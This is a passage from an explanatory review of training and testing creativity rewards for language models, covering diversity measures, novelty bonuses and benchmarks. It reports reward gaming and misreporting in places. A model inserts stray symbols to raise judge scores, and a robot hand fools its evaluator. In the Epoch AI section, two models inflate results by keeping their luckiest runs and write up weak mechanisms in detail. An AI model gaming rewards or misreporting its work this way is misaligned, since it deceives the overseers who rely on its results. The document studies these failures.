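| Exploitation of the distance measure | A set of outputs can score well without being varied in the way the designer meant | Outputs form a few tight groups | Use the distance to the nearest output, or a determinant |

Chen and colleagues lowered the weight of the identity matrix, which makes diversity count for more. On a set of general instructions, halving the weight raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.83 and the quality score slightly, from 6.56 to 6.72. Cutting it to a tenth raised the share to 0.96, but the text became noise and its quality score fell to 3.44. Random text, like the noisy television, always offers something new and therefore scores high on diversity. The useful range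 can end abruptly, so a designer should test several weights before a long run.

The gate in *Forty Shades of Blue* did not prevent every superficial kind of variety, so the method also subtracts reward for excessive length, answering in the wrong language and formatting errors. Without the language penalty, quality sometimes fell because the policy mixed languages. A response in another language can have a different embedding even if it says the same thing.

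*CreativeGame* (2026), which describes a system for generating computer games, deals with surface variation more directly. The system subtracts reward if a new version changes only a game's appearance. Most of the positive weight goes to the game's mechanics, and only 15 of the 90 available points go to a language model's creativity rating. According to the paper, that share is small because GPT-type models tend to rate everything 7 out of 10, so an 8 may just be noise, and because optimising for their ratings produces games that "sound creative" without having new mechanics.

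*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a simple example of reward gaming. A small model trained directly on a judge's scores inserted stray symbols and non-English text into its stories, and its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 to 13.58. A version trained in stages on comparisons between pairs of stories scored 7.52. The two versions differed in more than one way, so it isn't clear which change helped.

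Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend a city to visit and took 100 answers from each model. The answers showed both repetition and exploitation of the distance measure.

| Training | Different cities | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on quality alone | 2 | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality plus average distance between pairs | 4 | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37 |
| Quality plus the determinant | 11 | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22 |

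The average distance between pairs can be high even if the policy has only two answers. If it gives each answer twice and their embeddings point in opposite directions, the distance (1 minus the cosine) is 2 for four of the six pairs and 0 for the other two, so the average is 1.33. Four different answers whose embeddings are at right angles to one another average only 1. The determinant term scores the four different answers higher, at $\ln 16 = 2.77$ compared with $\ln 5 = 1.61$ for the repeated ones. Even so, the model trained with the determinant recommended Budapest nearly half the time.

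*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to reduce repetition without a diversity bonus. The method replaces the single reward with a range of possible rewards and scores a whole set of answers together. Suppose 60% of travellers want a big city and 40% want a beach, and each traveller sees two suggestions and takes the better one. Suggesting two big cities satisfies 60% of travellers, while suggesting a city and a beach satisfies all of them. Varied suggestions can therefore score higher, but strange ones don't help unless the designer's range of rewards covers people who would like them.

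### Unwanted results without any gaming

In the narrow sense, a reward is misspecified when the policy earns it as the designer intended but the result is still unwanted. Krakovna and colleagues also use "misspecification" for the flaws that make gaming possible, but the two problems need different repairs. If the designer judges that a rewarded output should never have counted as novel or good, the measure needs fixing. A more accurate measure doesn't help when the output is novel and passes every test of value but the designer still doesn't want it, because the policy would just produce more outputs like it.

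*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains how rewards can be misspecified in open-ended search, which keeps producing new things instead of optimising for one goal. The paper distinguishes what the experimenter ideally wants from the incentive built into the algorithm. In an ordinary task, the incentive translates the goal almost directly, as when accuracy stands for good classification. In open-ended search, the incentive is often only a guess about what will eventually lead to good results. For example, rewarding ideas that people were unlikely to have is a guess, because people benefit from only some of the ideas they would miss.

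The mildest result is strangeness for its own sake. If the gated reward from the earlier example has a novelty weight twice the KL weight, the best policy chooses among metaphors of equal value in inverse proportion to their probability under the frozen model. It would therefore offer a metaphor with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about 900 times as often as one with a probability of 9 in 100. The policy isn't gaming the reward, since both metaphors are acceptable and the rarer one is more novel. But a reader who wanted a fresh image for sleep probably doesn't care about that much extra rarity. A cap on the novelty bonus fixes this by giving no extra reward for novelty beyond a certain degree.

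### Ideas that people avoided for good reason

An availability score doesn't distinguish harmful ideas from overlooked ones, so harmful ideas can make up a surprisingly large share of the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a field has 1,000 plausible ideas, of which 20 are harmful. Researchers pursue 90% of the harmless ideas, leaving 98 untouched, but avoid 19 of the 20 harmful ones. Of the 117 untouched ideas, 16% are harmful, compared with 2% of the original 1,000. This share grows as researchers pursue more of the harmless ideas.

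The numbers are invented, and applying the argument to a reward for human unavailability is an inference. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss a more general version of the danger in their work on open-endedness. They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, while in the other, an agency controls what they study and restricts what they share. The controlled society may make little progress, but the free one may develop better biological or nuclear weapons along the way. Ecoffet and colleagues consider it unclear how to design a system that gets most of the benefit with little of the risk. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) adds that undirected creation of new knowledge could produce discoveries with harmful uses, and that the danger grows when a system acts on its discoveries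 immediately.

Both remedies in this literature are tentative. *Open-Endedness is Essential* suggests borrowing methods such as impact regularisation, which penalises an agent for large effects on its surroundings. That may restrain a robot, but a written proposal has no physical effects until someone carries it out. The suggestion in *OMNI* (2023) is more relevant to ideas. OMNI chooses new tasks for an agent using a model of what people find interesting, and the paper proposes updating that model with feedback from people or another AI system to make dangerous choices less likely. It says nobody yet knows how well this would work. A designer could add a similar review as a second check, withholding the novelty bonus from an idea if a reviewer can name a good reason why people have left it alone.

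### Outputs too unfamiliar to check

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) defines a system as open-ended if its outputs are both novel and learnable. Novel means that later outputs become increasingly hard to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable means that an observer who studies more outputs gets better at predicting the next. A reward for human unavailability covers only something like the first condition. If reviewers can't keep up with the outputs, their ratings of value become less reliable just as the novelty bonus grows. This is again an inference, but people can misjudge even simple outputs. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which made the human evaluator think it was grasping the object.

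*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) gives a reason for optimism by arguing that people can understand and evaluate an "alien" scientific hypothesis once someone has formulated it, even if they were unlikely to think of it themselves. This seems right for ideas like those of Artiles and colleagues, which combine familiar concepts. But understanding a hypothesis is often much easier than finding out whether it is true.

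Prakash and colleagues used density functional theory, a slower and more accurate way to calculate energies, to check some of the model's claims that a crystal was stable or nearly so. Where chemists already knew enough competing materials, the calculation confirmed 63 of 67 claims. For another 21 crystals with few known competitors, the calculated energies again agreed closely with the model's, but this couldn't settle whether the crystals were stable, because the competing materials were missing from both comparisons. The researchers understood each of these 21 claims, but to test one they would have to work out which other materials the crystal's elements can form and calculate those materials' energies too.

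They therefore recommend reporting how many known materials each claim of stability is based on, and treating crystals with few competitors as candidates instead of discoveries. A designer could do the same with research ideas by recording how many comparable, already tested ideas the judge could draw on. If there were very few, a person would review the idea or an experiment would test it before it earned the full novelty bonus. The most novel outputs would therefore take the most time and money to reward.

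## Testing whether the trained system is more creative

A successful training run raises the reward whether or not the system has become more creative, so the test has to use a measure that wasn't part of the reward. For example, if the judge used in training overrates ornate prose, an increase in ornate prose will look like progress when the same judge is used for testing. A different judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is doubtful when both are language models trained on similar text.

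Simple tests are worth running first because they can reveal a failed system within hours. Showing that a system has succeeded usually requires human judges, and for research ideas it requires experiments.

### Counting distinct good answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently, such as a request for a riddle. A model answers each prompt ten times. A classifier puts each answer into the first group that contains an equivalent one, or starts a new group if there is none. Two answers are equivalent if someone who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so changing the names in a story doesn't make it distinct.

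The number of groups is one score. The other, utility, is an average of the answers' quality in which repeats count as zero and later answers count for less:

$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\,n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience $p$, set to 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another answer. If a model offers a blanket (quality 8), another blanket, a boat (6) and a letter of resignation (9), it has given three distinct answers. Its utility is (8 + 0 + 0.64 × 6 + 0.512 × 9) / 2.952 = 5.6, compared with 2.7 for four blankets.

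The number of distinct answers and the utility score can rank models differently. In 2025, a Llama model with one billion parameters averaged 6.74 distinct answers out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88, but GPT-4o had the higher utility, 3.27 against 2.81. A designer should report both measures and check that the reward model used to calculate utility wasn't also used to train the policy.

The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs. If each comparison were independently wrong 20% of the time, ten versions of one answer would count as about two distinct answers, and ten different answers would count as between five and six. One model averaged 6.74, which is more than this error rate would allow, so the real errors can't be spread so evenly. Even so, the count is safer for comparing two models than for estimating how many ideas either one has.

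NoveltyBench measures the value of a model's answers and how much they differ from each other, but not whether they are new. Ten good, distinct metaphors would get full marks even if everybody already knew them. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can give more varied answers without any training if it is asked for a different answer each time and can see its earlier ones. A trained system should therefore have to outperform this prompting method.

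The essay *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* argues that scores for single outputs are easy to game, and proposes inexpensive tests that use a model repeatedly. In one, the model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, and repeats the process until two successive stories are the same. A model that produces little variety should reach that point sooner. Few training rewards measure anything like this, so the test is a useful extra check.

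### Quality on unusual prompts

A system can also become more varied by getting worse. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, look for this by measuring quality on unusual prompts only. They define creativity as novelty times quality, so raising quality by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score where novelty is 0.9, but 0.02 where it is 0.2. The test works on any existing benchmark:

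1. For each prompt, compute the share of its four-word sequences that are missing from the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models.
2. Compute the same share for the answers, averaged over all the models in the test.
3. Take the geometric mean of the two. Shares of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6.
4. Keep the quarter of prompts with the highest values, and average the quality of each model's answers to them.

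Matching word sequences is a poor way to find creative writing, but here it only selects the prompts. Every model then answers the same prompts, so a model gains little by using odd wording.

To check the idea, Wang and colleagues ranked models on a creative-writing benchmark and compared that ranking with one based on people's votes. The rankings correlated at 0.39 and 0.33 on the two most unusual fifths of the prompts, and at 0.06 to 0.15 on the other three. On the scale they used, a correlation of 0.39 means the rankings agree on the order of about 70% of pairs of models, while 0.06 means they agree on 53%.

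A similar pattern appeared on a set of difficult science questions, which few people would call a creativity test. The votes for creative writing also closely follow the models' overall ranking. A rise in quality on unusual prompts may therefore reflect general ability rather than creativity, though a large fall is still a warning.

| Method | Quality on unusual prompts | Novelty on all prompts |
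|---|---|---|
| None | 0.474 | 0.447 |
| Min-p sampling, which drops very unlikely tokens | 0.558 | 0.374 |
| Temperature raised by half | 0.441 | 0.495 |
| Temperature doubled | 0.212 | 0.610 |
| Creative preference optimisation, supervised stage only | 0.130 | 0.543 |
| Creative preference optimisation, with preference training | 0.098 | 0.560 |

The last two rows concern the method of Ismayilzada and colleagues, whose models had scored well on the formulas used to train them. On this test, which used a quality measure that was not part of the training, the models lost 73–79% of their quality on unusual prompts. The supervised version did nearly as badly as the full one, so the bonuses for novelty and surprise are probably not the main cause. A model that has learned to give short answers to creativity tests may do badly when the prompt calls for a whole story.

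### How many hints a model needs

Another test is whether a model can reach an idea published after its training data ended. The chance of sampling that exact idea is usually too small to measure directly, so *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help the model needs to reach it.

1. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the hidden idea and gives each answer a probability.
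2. A guide, which is a second model that has a summary of the paper, picks an answer.
3. The model pays $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability it gave that answer. An answer it thought 30% likely costs 1.74 bits.
4. The model continues until it submits an idea that a judge accepts as equivalent.

If the total cost is $K$ bits, the probability of reaching the idea with no guide satisfies

$$P(\text{success}) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-K}\right]$$

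If the model drew each answer at random from its own probabilities, it would make the same choices as the guide with probability $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the information in those choices, measured in bits. In one illustration, three answers totalling 7.38 bits lead to ResNet, a well-known neural network design, so the unaided model would reach it on average at least once in about 170 attempts.

Wen and colleagues used 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, after removing any that a model could recall from the title. The median number of bits needed was 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open model GLM 5.3. Seventy bits correspond to about one chance in $10^{21}$. This is a lower bound on the chance of one particular idea, so it doesn't mean that the models rarely have good ideas. On the papers Opus 5 solved, about 60%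 of the bits were used to identify missing concepts, most of which were outside its first guesses.

A designer can run this test before and after training. Needing ten fewer bits raises the lower bound about a thousandfold, and post-training can reduce the number by far more. Under a looser standard of equivalence, GLM 5.3 needed 53.4 bits, while its predecessor, built on the same pretrained model, needed 100.6. Two runs of Opus 5 differed by 1.4 bits under that standard and by 5.1 under the stricter one, so a reduction of a few bits is weak evidence of a real change.

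The test's targets are all ideas that people had, so a reward for ideas that people would miss could succeed and still worsen the system's result on the test. The backtest on later papers has the same problem. Wen and colleagues also point out that the test doesn't show whether a model can identify which ideas work.

### Blind ratings by experts

The standard way to have people rate creativity is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1982. As *DesignTaste* (2026) summarises it, evaluators who know the field judge the work independently of one another.

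Details of presentation can ruin such a test by giving away the experts' choices. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in its own pilot of 250 pairs, a program that always chose the first item would have matched the experts' preference 95.6% of the time, and one that used only a clue in the file names would have matched it 91.2% of the time. Designers therefore have to shuffle the items and remove file names, formatting and any other details of presentation that differ between sources.

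Experts also disagree with one another. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only judgments made with strong confidence. Even on the resulting 92 pairs, another researcher would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5's judgments matched the labels 60% of the time, which, like the results from RQ-Bench, is a reason not to replace the experts with a model. Someone testing a creativity reward should keep the disputed cases, even though discarding them makes a cleaner benchmark, because experts may disagree most about the most original outputs.

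The comparison also has to include outputs from the model before training, chosen in the same way, which the test with chess experts lacked.

### Carrying the ideas out

Experts who read a proposal have to guess whether it will work. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared ideas from natural language processing researchers with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers who didn't know where each idea came from rated the agent's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers'.

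In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested the ideas in practice by randomly assigning one to each of 43 researchers. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the agent 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind, scoring them from 1 to 10.

| Score | Experts' ideas, before → after | Agent's ideas, before → after |
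|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The agent's ideas fell significantly further than the experts' on all four scores. Afterwards they ranked below the experts' ideas, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that the agent's lead disappeared. Running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is, so the fall in novelty scores suggests that the first reviewers had overestimated the ideas' novelty. The people working on the agent's ideas worked fewer hours (94 compared with 113), but reviewers gave both groups' code the same average rating.

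Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which came to roughly $2,700 per idea before computing costs. If idea scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a one-point difference takes about 36 ideas per source, so comparing two sources would cost about $190,000.

Those results concern a model from 2024, and newer systems can run their own experiments, which makes ideas easier to test. *ResearchGym* (2026) gives an agent the data, baselines and scoring scripts from published papers but withholds the central method. The agent has up to 24 hours on one graphics processor to beat the baselines. *InnoGym* scores improvement and novelty separately on 18 engineering and scientific tasks. Some agents found novel approaches, but these weren't robust enough to improve results much.

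Peer review of the finished papers is a weaker test. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper produced entirely by an AI system passed the first round of review at a workshop, but the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

### Inventing a training method

The research group Epoch AI set a harder version of the task in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

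Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. Adjusting for time lowers the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A designer who relied on the models' write-ups to judge novelty would have been badly misled, because the write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did little and barely acknowledged the existing work behind those mechanisms.

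Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Having the right idea was evidently not enough, so a poor result alone doesn't show whether a system lacks ideas or can't carry them out. The test also covers only one invention, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

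### Experts beaten without an invention

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from the same month, appears to show the opposite. It gives models eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed second model writes the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. If the best human expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

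Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, takes the benchmark as evidence that AI systems are developing more of the creative intuitions behind good scientific taste. However, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a newly invented part. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined known parts, and a few changed a part. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained no newly invented parts either. Among the human submissions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined known parts, 8% changed a part, and none invented one.

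Both studies tested Fable 5.1. Its TasteVal multiplier was about 1.7, which is roughly expert level given the wide margin of error, but it couldn't get SDPO to work in Epoch AI's task. These results are compatible because the tasks demand different things. In TasteVal, the target is the best score that two or three experts could reach in 40 hours of computing. A model can match that score with existing techniques, and it gets quick feedback on whether each attempt helped. Epoch AI's task started from a baseline that already used strong existing techniques, and the model was compared with a successful published method.

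Quick feedback may matter a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. A creativity reward has to improve what a system does when existing techniques aren't enough, so a higher TasteVal score alone would be weak evidence that the reward had worked.

### A test plan for a metaphor generator

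Suppose a designer has trained a model to write original metaphors, using a reward that combines a model judge's ratings with embedding distance from human answers. The test could use 200 new prompts and compare the trained model with four other sources:

- the original model with the same prompt
- the original model with instructions to list several unusual metaphors and choose the best
- a model trained in the same way on value alone
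- 40 professional writers, who each answer five of the prompts.

Every model gets the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing its answer. The designer should train the system three times from different random seeds and use each version for a third of the prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run.

A group of 100 people answers 20 of the prompts. These people must not have supplied any answers for the reward. An idea that 3% of people would have has a 95% chance of appearing among 100 answers, so an idea missing from them is probably rare.

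| Check | Sample | Reject the reward if |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct good answers | Ten answers per prompt from each model | The trained model does no better than the original with the longer instructions |
| Creativity, rated blind | One pair per prompt against each rival model | Experts prefer the trained model in fewer than 115 of 200 pairs against any of them |
| Fit to the request, rated blind | The same pairs | Experts prefer the trained model in 85 or fewer |
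| Rarity among people | Ten answers to each of the 20 shared prompts | The trained model gives more good answers that nobody gave than the original does on fewer than 15 prompts |
| Copying | All answers, searched for long matches | It copies more often than the original |

Two experts judge each pair, and a third decides when they disagree. A model no more creative than its rival would win at least 115 of 200 pairs only about 2% of the time, while a model with a true win rate of 60% would pass about 79% of the time. The threshold of 15 prompts out of 20 is about equally strict. With the writers included, the first two experts make 1,600 comparisons, which takes about 53 hours at two minutes each.

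If the trained system loses to the writers, the designer can't claim that it matches professionals, but that isn't a reason to reject the reward. The comparison with the model trained on value alone matters more. If the trained system beats the original model but not the model trained on value alone, the novelty term has added nothing that the experts could detect, and the designer should remove it.
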